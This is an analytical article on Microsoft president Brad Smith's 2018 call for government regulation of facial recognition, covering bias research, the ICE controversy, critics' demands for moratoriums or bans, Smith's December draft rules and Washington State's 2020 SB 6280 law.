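# Brad Smith's 2018 argument for government regulation of facial recognition

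## The July 2018 post and its argument

On 13 July 2018 Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, published a blog post, *Facial recognition technology*, asking the United States government to regulate facial recognition, which Microsoft sold. Roberts and Lashinsky (2018), in *Microsoft’s Warning About a Powerful Technology*, put the post's length at "nearly 4,000" words. Smith mainly argued that elected governments, rather than technology companies alone, should set the rules for how police, public agencies and businesses use the technology. He conceded that a company asking for regulation of its own products "may seem unusual". Over the previous half year, academic researchers, civil liberties groups and Microsoft employees had pressed the industry on the subject.

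### How facial recognition works

Facial recognition software turns an image of a face into a numerical template and compares it with stored templates to identify the person. Developers train modern systems on examples, as the Federation of American Scientists explains in *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026). They show a neural network pairs of photographs and adjust its parameters, typically tens of millions of numbers, so that two pictures of the same person get a high similarity score and pictures of different people get a low one. After training, the network can compare faces it has never processed. The operator picks a cutoff score above which a pair counts as a match. A stricter cutoff produces fewer false matches but more missed ones.

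The software does two jobs. Verification compares a face with the stored face of one known person to confirm a claimed identity, as when a phone unlocks for its owner. Identification compares an unknown face with many stored faces to find a match, as when a detective checks a still from a security camera against a collection of mugshots. Identification is harder because every stored face is another chance for a false match. If the software makes one false match in every 33,000 comparisons, the risk is negligible for a phone, but a search against 300,000 stored faces will return about nine wrong matches on average. The operator can reduce false matches by requiring a closer resemblance, but the software will then miss more of the right people. Both kinds of error are more common when a face is blurred or half-hidden.

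Smith worried mostly about identification, especially its use for ongoing surveillance, in which an agency follows a particular person's movements through public places. He said the issue had become more urgent because cameras and machine learning had improved, more photographs were online, and cloud computing could connect all of this to live cameras.

### The first half of 2018

Research on bias had given the industry its first embarrassment of the year. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial products that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Joy Buolamwini worked at the MIT Media Lab, and Timnit Gebru at Microsoft's own research arm. They judged the usual test collections too pale and too male, so they built a new one from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist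 assigned each face a type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale of skin colour, and the researchers counted the first three types as lighter and the last three as darker. They ran the products in April and May 2017, with these error rates:

| Product | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
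| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Microsoft's product had the lowest overall error rate of the three, at 6.3%, but it was wrong about one in five darker-skinned women. Poorer photographs from the African parliaments might have explained the gap, so Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the analysis using only the South African portraits, which were of good and consistent quality. In that analysis, all of Microsoft's errors were on darker-skinned women.

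None of this measured facial recognition in the strict sense, because guessing a person's gender is a different task from matching a face to an identity. Buolamwini and Gebru left verification and identification to future work. Smith blurred this distinction in July when he wrote that systems in use were more accurate at "identifying persons with lighter complexions". He was more exact in his follow-up post that December, Microsoft's *Facial recognition*, where he described errors in determining gender. But the broader worry had separate support in a 2012 study cited by Buolamwini and Gebru, which found that recognition systems used by American police were less accurate for women, Black people and young adults.

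The figures in the table are now out of date, but gaps in identity matching persist. In tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, the ten best systems made on average about 23 times as many false matches for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The chief scientist of one leading vendor told the federation that the difference between racial groups in practice is closer to 1.5 times.

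In May the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) shifted attention from accuracy to customers. It released emails between Amazon employees and local police, obtained through freedom of information requests and described in its *Emails Show How Amazon Is Selling Facial Recognition System to Law Enforcement*. Orlando, Florida, had used Amazon's product, Rekognition, to search footage from the city's cameras. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, had built a phone app that let deputies check any picture against 300,000 stored faces. VentureBeat reported that in most cases Amazon charged as little as $400 for setup and a few dollars a month after that. The Register reported in *Folks are shocked* (2018) that Google and Microsoft also pitched image and facial analysis to public and private customers.

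In January, Microsoft's marketing post *Federal agencies continue to advance capabilities with Azure Government* (2018) announced that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had cleared the company's government cloud service to handle the agency's most sensitive unclassified data. Microsoft wrote that the service could help ICE staff "accelerate facial recognition and identification". In June, during a national outcry over the separation of migrant children from their parents at the southern border, a tweet about the post spread quickly. BuzzFeed News reported in *Microsoft Removed And Then Replaced A Reference To Working With ICE* that an employee deleted the passage and the company then restored it.

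More than 100 Microsoft employees signed an open letter to the chief executive, Satya Nadella, which Gizmodo printed in *Microsoft Employees Pressure Leadership to Cancel ICE Contract*. They wanted the company to cancel its $19.4 million contract with ICE, refuse clients who violate international human rights law, and open its government contracts to review. Bach (2018) reports in *CEO Satya Nadella Says He’s Against Family Separation* that Nadella called the family separations "abhorrent" but kept the contract, which he said covered email, calendars, messaging and documents.

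Smith repeated in July that the contract "isn't being used for facial recognition at all". This is hard to reconcile with the January boast. Microsoft had already added facial recognition to its government cloud, as Biometric Update reported in *Microsoft Azure Government now includes facial and emotion recognition feature*, and the company told BuzzFeed News that the feature was available to ICE. The accounts, all of which come from Microsoft, are consistent if ICE could have used the feature but had not.

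### Elected governments and the authority to decide

Smith's argument has four premises, the first of which concerns who should decide how facial recognition is used. Police can use it to find a missing child or spot a terrorist walking into an arena, but a government can also use it to compile a database of everyone who attended a political rally. Someone has to weigh these uses against each other, and Smith wrote that in a democratic republic there is "no substitute for decision making by our elected ...". He thought it more sensible for an elected government to regulate companies than for unelected companies to regulate a government.

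That last contrast is imprecise, because a company does not regulate the government by refusing to sell it software. The government can still build the software or buy it elsewhere. The employees who wrote to Nadella were asking for this kind of refusal, and one can accept everything Smith said about democratic authority and still think they had a point.

The premise is stronger as a criticism of how facial recognition was already being used in 2018. A 2016 investigation cited by Buolamwini and Gebru reported that at least 117 million Americans were in police facial recognition networks, and it described police use as unregulated. Washington County's deputies had their app because the sheriff's office had signed up for a cheap cloud service. If the trade-off belongs to legislators, buyers and sellers had been making it in their place. The premise doesn't settle what should happen until legislators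 act. Smith let use continue. The ACLU's legislative counsel, starting from much the same principle, argued in a statement published the same day by the ACLU of Northern California that Congress should impose a moratorium on use because nobody had ever explicitly authorized the technology.

### Why one company's restraint might fail

Smith's next premise is about competition. Even if one or several companies change their practices, he wrote, "problems will remain if others do not", and governments will still be able to buy the technology from those others. In December he used a better-known phrase for this concern, a commercial "race to the bottom".

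A small example shows the mechanism. The numbers are invented, purely for illustration. Two vendors, A and B, sell equally good software, and a police force wants to buy a system for ongoing surveillance. The contract is worth 10 in profit, and if both vendors offer to sell they split it. Both would prefer that the system not exist, because once it goes live the public loses trust in the whole industry, which costs each vendor 6 no matter who made the sale. The payoffs, with A's first, are:

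| | B holds back | B sells |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −6, 4 |
| **A sells** | 4, −6 | −1, −1 |

If B holds back, A earns 4 by selling and nothing by holding back. If B sells, A loses 1 by selling and 6 by holding back. Whatever B does, A does better by selling, and the same is true for B. Both therefore sell and end up at −1, although each would have ended up at 0 if both had held back. A changes little by dropping out on principle, because B then takes the whole contract and the police still get their system.

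If a law fines any vendor 6 for the sale, a vendor that sells alone gets −2, which is worse than the 0 it would get by holding back. A vendor that sells alongside its rival gets −7, which is worse than the −6 it would get by holding back. Holding back is then the better choice whatever the rival does. The fine has to apply to both vendors, because if it applies only to A, B will go on selling. This is why Smith asked for a "common regulatory framework".

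The result depends on who bears the loss of 6 from a sale. If it falls only on the vendor that sells, through angry staff and lost customers, a vendor whose rival is already selling now does better to stay out, though one sale still goes through. If the seller's loss rises above 10, nobody sells and no law is needed. In the summer of 2018, campaigners were trying to increase that loss at Amazon and Microsoft. Their strategy was coherent, but it had to work on every capable vendor, including those with no famous brand to protect and no discontented engineers.

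The example also assumes that vendors are interchangeable, which was only partly true in 2018. Several companies offered such services, so a police force that Microsoft turned away could buy from another. But VentureBeat reported that Amazon's Rekognition was cheaper than the products of older suppliers such as NEC, and better in several respects. If Amazon had withdrawn, some police forces would have paid more for a worse product, and others might not have bought one. One company's restraint can therefore slow the spread of a technology without stopping it, and that delay has some value for people waiting for a law.

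Smith gave his fullest account of this premise on 6 December 2018 in a talk at the Brookings Institution in Washington, transcribed in its *Facial Recognition* (2018). He said that Microsoft had turned down deals, but that no company wants to act on principle while less thoughtful rivals "cause the market to tip". The moderator, Darrell West, asked whether self-restraint was viable if another company was going to sell to the police. Smith did not quite say that it was. He answered that complying with the law is the one decision that every company with even a little responsibility can easily be persuaded to make. He admitted that competitors in other countries might have no such law. That gap matters less for American agencies than it seems to, because a law restricting the police binds them wherever the software comes from, but it matters a good deal for sales abroad.

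### The record of regulation in other industries

Smith cited cars to show that regulation need not ruin a product. He wrote that the auto industry resisted rules for decades in the twentieth century, but that most people now appreciate the resulting rules on seat belts, air bags and fuel efficiency. He made the same point about air safety, food and medicines. He also cited privacy law, which Microsoft had asked Congress for in 2005, arguing that consumers trust companies more when everyone follows clear rules.

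Smith offered the comparison without figures, and it fits some of the dangers he described better than others. An air bag protects the person who bought the car, but someone a camera picks out on the street has usually bought nothing and cannot take their business elsewhere. Cars are dangerous mainly when something goes wrong. Software that misidentifies people is dangerous in the same way, so minimum standards and testing are a natural remedy for misidentification. Ongoing surveillance, however, becomes more dangerous as the software improves, because an agency can follow someone more completely. Smith recognized this when he wrote that the issues "go well beyond questions of bias", but product safety law offers little guidance on surveillance.

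Medicines are also an awkward precedent because a drug company needs a regulator's approval before it can sell a drug. Smith noted that information technology, unlike pharmaceutical products, usually spreads quickly and broadly, and he concluded that companies should move more slowly. He did not ask for approval before sale, the feature of drug regulation that would have constrained Microsoft most.

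### Can a government regulate itself?

Smith's remaining premise is that only a government can effectively manage its own use of a technology. The obvious objection is that the regulator is also the user, so agencies that find facial recognition useful have a strong incentive to give themselves lenient rules. Less than a month before the post appeared, many of Microsoft's own employees had decided that one such agency could not be trusted.

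Smith addressed his appeal to Congress specifically, rather than to the government as a whole. He wanted it to strengthen its oversight of the technology "across the executive branch", which includes ICE. The executive branch had shown little interest of its own in such oversight. The White House had set up a task force on artificial intelligence in May, but it had not taken up the controversial uses that Smith listed, as Vanian (2018) observed in *Microsoft President* on the day of the post.

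Smith proposed a bipartisan expert commission to address doubts that members of Congress understood technology well enough. Congress creates such bodies to study a problem and recommend laws. He wrote that it had set up 28 in the previous decade, on subjects from the protection of children in disasters to the future of the army, and he cited the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 as a model. The new commission would advise on legislation and on how Congress should supervise federal agencies. Smith hoped for a law that "outlasts a single administration", because an agency that does something objectionable today may do something laudable tomorrow. The reverse is equally possible, and later events support his case for a lasting law. By 2026, ICE was using facial recognition to identify people and determine their immigration status, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

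Separating the legislature from the agencies meets the objection in principle, but in practice the plan depends on much that may not happen. A commission can only make recommendations, which Congress can ignore. Legislators answer to voters who want crimes solved as well as to voters who fear surveillance. The customers in the ACLU's emails were a city and a county, which congressional oversight of the executive branch does not cover, and Smith gave states and cities no role in July. By December he had lost some patience with the plan himself. He wanted to move "beyond study and discussion", published draft rules, and told the Brookings Institution audience that a state might well act before Congress did.

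Years later, the self-management Smith had called for was still in doubt. *A Forensic Without the Science*, a Georgetown Law report on American criminal investigations, urges readers to question any assumption that adequate controls exist.

The word "only" is also too strong. A vendor can limit use through its contracts or by refusing requests, and Smith reported in the same post that Microsoft had been doing so. The defensible version of the premise is that only a government can impose limits that cover every agency and that no agency can escape by changing supplier. That version depends on the competition premise and is about as strong as that premise.

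### Questions for lawmakers, duties for companies

Smith put eight questions to governments instead of proposing rules. On the state's use of the technology, he asked whether police use should be subject to human oversight, with limits on treating an unaided facial recognition match as evidence of guilt or innocence, and whether civilians should oversee national security uses. He also asked what legal measures would prevent racial profiling while permitting beneficial uses, and whether public authorities and others should have to meet a minimum standard of accuracy. On businesses and individual rights, he asked whether shops must post a visible notice, when companies must obtain consent before collecting images, whether people may know which stored photographs carry their names, and what legal recourse someone has after a misidentification.

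Smith chose these questions well. In the same passage, he warned that authorities might rely on flawed technology to decide whom to arrest, and the Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States after false matches, mostly of Black people, by March 2026. But asking the questions did not commit anyone to an answer. The list, which Smith said was not exhaustive, also omits the question the ACLU was asking, whether the police should use the technology at all.

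Smith accepted that technology companies had four duties. They should work to reduce bias, by improving their data and hiring a more diverse workforce. They should adopt published principles, which Microsoft promised to draw up within a few months, after talking to customers, academics and human rights groups. They should deploy the technology more slowly and tell customers plainly what it can and cannot do. They should also take part in the public debate, sharing what they know with officials and civil liberties groups. Smith acknowledged a difficulty that the ICE affair had highlighted. A company can monitor a complete facial recognition service that it sells fairly closely, but it has much less control over a customer who rents ordinary computing power and builds a system on top of it.

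The post contained no draft rules. Smith did not call for a moratorium or offer to stop selling to governments or police forces, though Microsoft later restricted sales to police. In the meantime, the company relied on its own judgement, and Smith wrote that it had turned down some customers because it saw greater risks to human rights. This reliance is in tension with his argument that decisions by technology companies were an "inadequate substitute" for decisions by the public's representatives.

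The two statements are compatible, since an inadequate substitute may be better than nothing while the law is missing. They are harder to reconcile with what he said about competition. If a refused customer buys from a rival, the refusals kept Microsoft uninvolved but protected hardly anyone. If the refusals did protect people, Smith understated both the value of a company's restraint and the case of the employees who had asked for more of it in June. Outsiders could not tell which was true, because Smith did not identify the customers Microsoft had turned away or the standard it had applied.

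## Replies to the post and Smith's draft rules, 2018 to early 2019

Michael Posner of New York University supported most of Smith's argument in *How Microsoft Is Sparking a Crucial Conversation on Facial Recognition Technology* (2018), published in Forbes on the day Smith's post appeared. He also asked for outside checks on vendors, which could have shown whether Microsoft's refusals protected anyone. He agreed that governments should make the rules but warned that they too often misuse the technology, especially in policing and security. He thought an expert commission would be critically important, though "not a panacea".

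Posner complained that Smith asked too little of companies. Posner wanted them to negotiate specific industry standards with other interested groups, base those standards on international human rights norms, and submit to independent assessment. A shared standard would ease the competition problem only among the companies that signed it.

### A moratorium or a ban

In a statement from the ACLU of Northern California, ACLU legislative counsel Neema Singh Guliani called Microsoft "absolutely right" that police use of facial recognition needed full analysis and debate. She was asking Congress for a moratorium and also wanted Microsoft, Amazon and others to stop selling the technology to governments. Unlike a halt in sales, a moratorium would stop agencies from using software they already had.

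George Brostoff, chief executive of the biometrics company SensibleVision, criticized Smith for singling out one technology "and not all biometrics methods", as Biometric Update reported in *SensibleVision CEO George Brostoff criticizes Microsoft call for facial recognition regulation*. He pointed out that a face, unlike a fingerprint or an iris, is always in public view. Woodrow Hartzog, a professor of law and computer science at Northeastern University, saw that visibility as a reason to single out facial recognition. In *We Built an ‘Unbelievable’ (but Legal) Facial Recognition Machine*, a 2019 press article excerpted on the site of Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, he said that faces are hard to hide and visible from far away. He added that databases of law-abiding people's names and faces, such as driving licence records, already exist.

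In August 2018, Hartzog and Evan Selinger, a philosopher at the Rochester Institute of Technology, had argued against any use of facial recognition, even under regulation. *Facial Recognition Is the Perfect Tool for Oppression* compared the technology to the Trojan horse. They argued that people let it into their homes and devices because they like the convenience of doing without passwords and finding every photograph of their children at once, and the promise that police will find the missing and catch the guilty. In their view, once the technology has become central to more of people's lives, a government has an instrument of control that no earlier government had. Hartzog and Selinger wanted a ban with no planned end, whereas the ACLU's moratorium could end once Congress had debated the technology and passed a law.

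Another essay on the Stanford CIS site argues that rules would not be enough because the most advertised benefits require ubiquitous surveillance and loose handling of data, which privacy and civil rights rules exist to prevent. That is true of some benefits but not others. To spot a missing child in a crowd, police need cameras running facial recognition wherever the child might be. A phone that unlocks for its owner needs one stored template and no camera network, so a law could in principle allow verification and forbid the rest. Hartzog later argued in *Normalizing Facial Recognition Technology and The End of Obscurity* that even benign uses get people accustomed to the technology, and that current American laws speed this up until mass surveillance is nearly inevitable. Most of the disagreement between Smith and the supporters of a ban is about this prediction of how people and legislatures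 will behave.

### From questions to proposed laws

Smith replaced his July questions with proposals in a post accompanying his Brookings Institution speech of 6 December 2018. He wanted governments to start legislating in 2019 against biased decisions, intrusions on privacy, and surveillance that threatens democratic freedoms. He wrote that facial recognition was just starting to spread and would be much harder to control in five years.

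He also announced six principles that Microsoft would adopt for itself. The laws would bind every company or agency they covered, while the principles bound only Microsoft. The two lists overlap, but the verbs differ:

| Subject | Proposed law | Microsoft's own principle |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Vendors must explain capabilities and limits in plain terms | Microsoft will document and communicate them |
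| Independent testing | Vendors must let outsiders test their services and publish the results | No separate principle |
| Human review | Users must have people review results before consequential decisions | Microsoft will "encourage and help" customers to keep human control |
| Discrimination | Users must obey existing discrimination law | Microsoft's terms of service will prohibit unlawful discrimination |
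| Notice | Users must post a conspicuous notice | Microsoft will encourage private customers to give notice |
| Consent | Entering after seeing the notice counts as consent | Microsoft will encourage private customers to secure consent |
| Police tracking of a specified person | Police need a court order or an emergency | Microsoft will advocate for safeguards, and will not deploy the technology where it believes freedoms are at risk |

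Under the remaining principle, fairness, Microsoft promised to "strive" to treat all people fairly. The company planned to put all six principles into operation by the end of March 2019.

The principles allowed sales to governments but would restrict some uses. Smith gave examples in January, which Biometric Update reported in *Microsoft prepares to operationalize principles for responsible use of facial recognition*. Microsoft would decline to support public surveillance in a country where it doubted that the authorities would respect human rights, or American police uses that carried an undue risk of discrimination. These examples were closer to a stated standard than anything in the July post, but Microsoft would apply the standard itself, and Smith promised internal monitoring rather than the independent assessment Posner had wanted.

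### Documentation and testing

Under two of Smith's proposed laws, vendors would have to document what their software can and cannot do, in language that customers and consumers understand. They would also have to let outside groups test it for accuracy and unfair bias. He compared the documentation to grocery labels, and the testers to Consumer Reports, an American organisation that rates products. A vendor selling over the internet would provide an application programming interface through which the testers' software could send images to the service and collect the results.

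A dispute that summer had shown why testers might need a legal right. In July 2018 the ACLU used Amazon's Rekognition to compare photographs of all 535 members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs. According to the ACLU, the software wrongly matched 28 members, a disproportionate number of whom were people of colour. *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2018) excerpts Amazon's objection that the ACLU had left the confidence threshold at its default of 80%, when the company recommended 99% for cases that need high accuracy. *Coalition Pressures Amazon, Microsoft, and Google to Keep Facial Recognition Surveillance Away* (Abril, 2019) reports an Amazon manager's written claim that at 99% the misidentification rate fell to zero against a collection 30 times as large.

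The zero figure counts only false matches and leaves out missed ones. The ACLU's result still applies to any police force that never changes the default setting. In December, Smith complained, without naming anyone, that some vendors had responded to advocacy groups' tests almost immediately with "rejections and criticism". He also noted that NIST had just tested 127 algorithms from 45 companies, but that some companies had not submitted theirs.

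The testing law had a practical advantage over the others, because everyone would benefit if just one influential state passed it. Smith told the Brookings Institution audience that once a vendor opens its service to testers in one place, the results are available everywhere. The law would also have been a small burden for Microsoft, whose algorithms had come at or near the top in the NIST test, and a market leader gains when buyers can compare products. Smith meant to reassure when he said Microsoft wanted laws "not because we’re behind, but because we are ahead", but the remark also describes a commercial interest.

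Smith was less ready to support a minimum standard of accuracy, a question he had raised in July. When West, the moderator, asked about one, Smith proposed first giving an informed market a couple of years to solve the problem. "If not, then we may need more protections," he said.

On 11 December the ACLU of Washington replied that better products would not remove the main danger. *The best way to prevent a surveillance state is not to build* (2018) argued that facial recognition would draw on skewed criminal justice data and direct still more policing at communities of colour and immigrants. On this view, an accurate system can do as much damage as a faulty one, even if no one involved is biased. Smith's testing proposals do not answer this objection, because they treat bias mainly as a matter of errors.

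### Human review and discrimination law

Smith would require meaningful review by a trained person before anyone made a final decision in a "consequential" case, including one that might cause bodily or emotional harm, affect fundamental rights, or restrict someone's freedom or privacy. He conceded that people make errors and have biases too, but he did not specify what a reviewer should check or how to deal with reviewers who routinely accept the computer's matches. In July he had asked whether police may treat a match as evidence of guilt, but his December proposals included no rule on this. They would not stop police from arresting someone on a match alone, provided a trained officer had looked at it first.

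Smith's proposal on discrimination added no new duty. He presented it as a reminder that organisations must still follow existing law when they use software. This reminder is useful for careless buyers, but it does little to address the ACLU of Washington's concern about harm that can occur without any individual doing wrong.

### Notice and inferred consent

Any organisation using facial recognition to identify consumers would have to post a conspicuous notice. The law would then treat anyone who walked in, or kept using a website, as having consented. People who disliked this could "vote with their feet". The notice requirement would burden businesses slightly, but the consent rule would help them, since a shop could cite it against a customer who complained that she had never agreed.

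The ACLU of Washington replied that notice and consent had already failed on phones, where people click through agreements because every company collects data and nobody can opt out. A person with a disability or a low income cannot avoid the only grocery store in the neighbourhood. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, asked whether someone who refuses a face scan at the only airport in an area loses the right to travel. It added that people cannot change their faces after a data breach. Selinger and Hartzog (2019), in *The Inconsentability of Facial Surveillance*, went further and argued that nobody can give valid consent to face surveillance, because the risks are too opaque for an individual to judge and one person's permission cannot cover what everyone loses when nobody can go unrecognised in public.

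Smith had acknowledged that consumer groups would want more than he proposed and that European law already went further, and he suggested that the United States take "one quick step" and learn from it. At Brookings, he described implied consent as a starting point, for particular uses only. West asked whether the law should let an organisation use a face image only for the purpose for which it first collected it. Smith said the idea deserved a robust discussion, and that Microsoft had offered "a more limited step".

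This is a fair reply to anyone who thought the consent rule too weak to be final, but it doesn't help a customer who has only one grocery store to shop at. Stronger consent rules also need not amount to a ban. The Future of Privacy Forum, for example, asks for express consent when a company enrols someone in a facial recognition database, in *Calls for Regulation on Facial Recognition Technology*.

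Smith also offered some evidence that people care about privacy. Since May 2018, he said, 2 million people in the European Union and 3 million in the United States had used Microsoft's tools for controlling their data. Each figure is less than 1% of the population. Not everyone is a Microsoft customer, but the numbers give some support to the worry that a safeguard reaches few people if each person has to act to use it.

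### Court orders and general scanning

Under Smith's draft rules, police could use facial recognition for ongoing surveillance of a specified person in public only with a court order, or in an emergency involving imminent danger of death or serious injury. Judges would mostly require probable cause, the usual standard for a search warrant, with narrow exceptions such as the search for a missing person. Smith based this on *Carpenter v. United States*, in which the Supreme Court had ruled 5–4 in June 2018 that police need a warrant for phone company records showing where someone has been. He argued that the law should protect people from being tracked by their faces as it does from being tracked by their phones. The ACLU of Washington agreed entirely with him on this point.

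The group objected to what the rule left out. It wrote that police had often ignored similar emergency provisions enacted after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that a limit on tracking specified people would still let a government scan everybody. The way the software works supports the second point, because to follow one suspect through a city, the system has to compare every passing face with the suspect's template. Police could also run the same cameras against a long watch list and record each match once, without following anyone, and Smith's rule would not clearly require a court order for this.

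Smith had warned that a government could follow "everyone everywhere", but he wrote the rule for people whom police had already picked out. He wanted to encourage other government uses, subject to his general protections. This was the most damaging objection to the December proposals, and Smith did not answer it in the post or the speech.

The ACLU of Washington also accused Smith of assuming that widespread adoption was inevitable, when a democracy can first decide whether it wants the technology at all. Smith defended going ahead by citing the technology's benefits. He wrote that police in New Delhi had identified almost 3,000 missing children in a four-day trial, and that researchers had used the software to help diagnose a rare genetic disease. He proposed to handle the risks by starting with limited laws. When a member of the Brookings audience suggested more consultation before any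 law, he said he wanted "a few carts that are reasonably sized" and would learn from those. But he proposed no expiry date or scheduled review that would make legislators revisit the law. This is a weakness by his own reasoning. If the genie is hard to contain after five years, as he warned, a weak first law that lets the technology spread makes a stronger second law harder to pass.

### The January 2019 letters

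On 15 January 2019 a coalition of more than 85 groups, including the ACLU, wrote to Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Human Rights Watch (2019) signed and published the letter to Microsoft. The letter commended Smith for acknowledging the dangers but called his safeguards "wholly inadequate". It repeated the objection about general scanning and asked Microsoft not to provide its Face API product to governments. The groups argued that no meaningful debate about ethical use was possible if the technology was already spreading through government agencies.

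Smith rejected the demand the following month. Zee Business' *Stopping facial recognition tech will be cruel* quoted him as saying that a sweeping ban on all government use "risks being cruel in its humanitarian effect", and gave the diagnosis of rare diseases as an example. The example has some force against the coalition's demand, which covered sales to any government and so would include public hospitals, but not against a halt limited to police and immigration agencies. Software that looks for signs of disease in a face also doesn't need to identify the person.

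Google had already gone further than Microsoft. In December 2018, in a post mostly about screening for diabetic eye disease, Google announced that its cloud business would not offer "general-purpose facial recognition APIs" before working through important technology and policy questions. The coalition described this as a promise not to sell a surveillance product until its dangers had been addressed, which is firmer than Google's wording. Google did not specify the questions or say whether police and armed forces could still buy such technology, as IAPP noted in *Google's cloud business to stop selling general-purpose facial recognition tech*. Even so, a large company had held back a product without a law requiring it to, although police could still buy the technology from Amazon, as Smith's competition premise would predict.

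Amazon kept selling Rekognition, its facial recognition product, to governments. Human Rights Watch and the other signatories told the company that more than 400 of its employees objected, that the FBI was piloting Rekognition, and that Amazon had discussed it with ICE. Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, had suggested that society would develop an "immune response" to bad uses of technology.

Within weeks Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), was also asking for legislation. Its policy chief, Michael Punke, supported a national framework in *Some Thoughts on Facial Recognition Legislation* and opposed banning a technology because it might be misused. He wrote that the company had received no reports of misuse by police in more than two years, though it would receive one only if someone noticed misuse and told Amazon. The division's head, Andy Jassy, welcomed federal legislation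 in June, as Hellmann (2019) reported in *Amazon speaks out in favor of regulating facial-recognition technology*. In September Bezos called facial recognition "a perfect example" of where regulation is needed and said his staff were working on it, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon announces facial recognition support after own technology faces privacy concerns* (2019).

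Punke's guidelines overlapped with Smith's proposals on human review and public notice. They were stricter in one respect, since Punke wrote that police should never act on a match alone. He also recommended the 99% threshold and regular public reports from police on their use of the technology. But the guidelines did not specifically require police to get a court order before using facial recognition to follow someone.

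## Washington's 2020 law and its influence on other states

Smith's draft rules reached a legislature within weeks, when senators in Washington State, Microsoft's home, introduced the Washington Privacy Act (Senate Bill 5376) in January 2019. Most of the bill concerned consumer privacy and followed European law, but one part regulated facial recognition. Microsoft helped draft the bill, according to MacSurfer's *Microsoft Looms Over the Privacy Debate in Its Home State*, a reprint of a January 2020 Wired article. The wording supports this, since Smith's December post proposed limits on "ongoing surveillance of specified individuals in public spaces" and the Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill Report* on SB 5376 uses the same phrase. The Senate passed the bill by 46 votes to 1 in March (MyNorthwest, 2019).

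### The ACLU's rival bill

The ACLU drafted a competing bill, according to Biometric Update's *Dueling Washington State facial recognition bills spark regulation debate*. The Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill 5528* (2019) would have barred state and local agencies from using facial recognition until three conditions were met. The attorney general would have had to certify that independent tests of the five most common systems showed no statistically significant differences in accuracy by race, skin tone, ethnicity, gender or age. A task force of fifteen people from communities with a history of being surveilled would have had to report on the technology's dangers. The legislature would then have had to pass a law with suitable restrictions. Anyone whose face an agency scanned illegally could have sued the state for at least $1,000.

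Microsoft lobbied against this moratorium, and one of its attorneys told a committee that the measure would block beneficial government uses. At the World Economic Forum in Davos that January, Joy Buolamwini had asked Smith about a moratorium on police use, and he had declined to support one.

The Senate bill never left its first committee, according to the history in LegiScan's *WA SB5528* (2019). Its companion bill in the House lasted longer, but by March the House Appropriations Committee had reduced it to a single rule. Under the Washington State Legislature's *Second Substitute House Bill 1654* (2019), police could not use a match as "the sole basis to establish probable cause". Smith's December proposals had no such rule.

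SB 5376 also failed. The House never voted on it, despite talks in which seven legislators met five times in three days. The ACLU described these as closed-door negotiations with Microsoft, Amazon, Comcast and a state business association, according to Biometric Update's *Proposed Washington State facial recognition and data privacy law stalls in House*. By then Microsoft was resisting the House's version of a bill it had helped write. Wired reported that the company objected to a new requirement that vendors certify, before deployment, that their software worked equally well for all skin tones and genders. In *Our support for meaningful privacy protection through the Washington Privacy Act*, Microsoft also complained that the House's changes would have effectively banned many uses of facial recognition, even when police faced an imminent terrorist threat and had no time to get a court order.

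Both reasons may be true, but the first is more awkward for Smith's argument. In the same post, Microsoft repeated his comparison with regulated products such as cars and medicines. Yet it opposed a House proposal similar to the requirement that drug makers show a product works before selling it.

### Joe Nguyen and Senate Bill 6280

In January 2020 the sponsors split the subject between two bills. SB 6281, a new Washington Privacy Act, covered companies, and SB 6280 covered state and local government. Senator Joe Nguyen, the lead sponsor of SB 6280, was a programme manager at Microsoft. Washington's legislators serve part-time, and Nguyen told Wired that he needed the job because he had three children and a mortgage. He said that he was concerned about misuse of the technology, and that the bill would need many votes besides his own.

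This led OneZero and Quartz to report that a Microsoft employee wrote the law, which is more than the evidence supports. OneZero's article, *A Microsoft Employee Literally Wrote Washington’s Facial Recognition Law*, shows only that Nguyen sponsored the bill. Microsoft said it was one of dozens of organisations that legislators had invited to comment on early drafts. Nguyen's record is also mixed, because a year earlier he had been one of the three Senate sponsors of the ACLU's moratorium. There was still a conflict of interest, because a Microsoft employee sponsored a bill about a Microsoft product, and Microsoft's policy director, Ryan Harkins, testified for it.

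Only Nguyen and Harkins testified in favour at that first hearing, according to the Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill Report SB 6280* (2020). The ACLU of Washington wanted a moratorium instead. The state's sheriffs and police chiefs opposed the bill because they thought that nobody expects privacy in public places and that a warrant was therefore unnecessary there.

The House then made the bill much stricter. According to the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report ESSB 6280* (2020), the committee version required an agency to get its elected council's approval twice, once to start the process and once to use the software. It also required agencies already using facial recognition to stop until they complied, and police to get a warrant for any surveillance. The Washington State Legislature's *Final Bill Report ESSB 6280* (2020) records that the Senate refused to accept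 the House's amendments and then rejected a first compromise. The final version dropped these three House provisions. It passed on 12 March by 53 to 43 in the House and 27 to 21 in the Senate, much closer than the 46 to 1 vote of the year before. Governor Jay Inslee signed it on 31 March 2020, and it took effect in July 2021.

### What an agency has to do

Under the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute Senate Bill 6280* (2020), a county sheriff who wants software that compares security camera stills with mugshots must first file a notice of intent with the county council and state the purpose. A state agency files with the state's technology services board instead.

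The sheriff's office then writes an accountability report that names the vendor and software version and describes what the software can do, including foreseeable uses the office is not planning. The report also covers who may use the system, how long the office will keep the data, how often the software makes false matches, and how the system might affect civil liberties. The vendor must disclose any complaints of bias.

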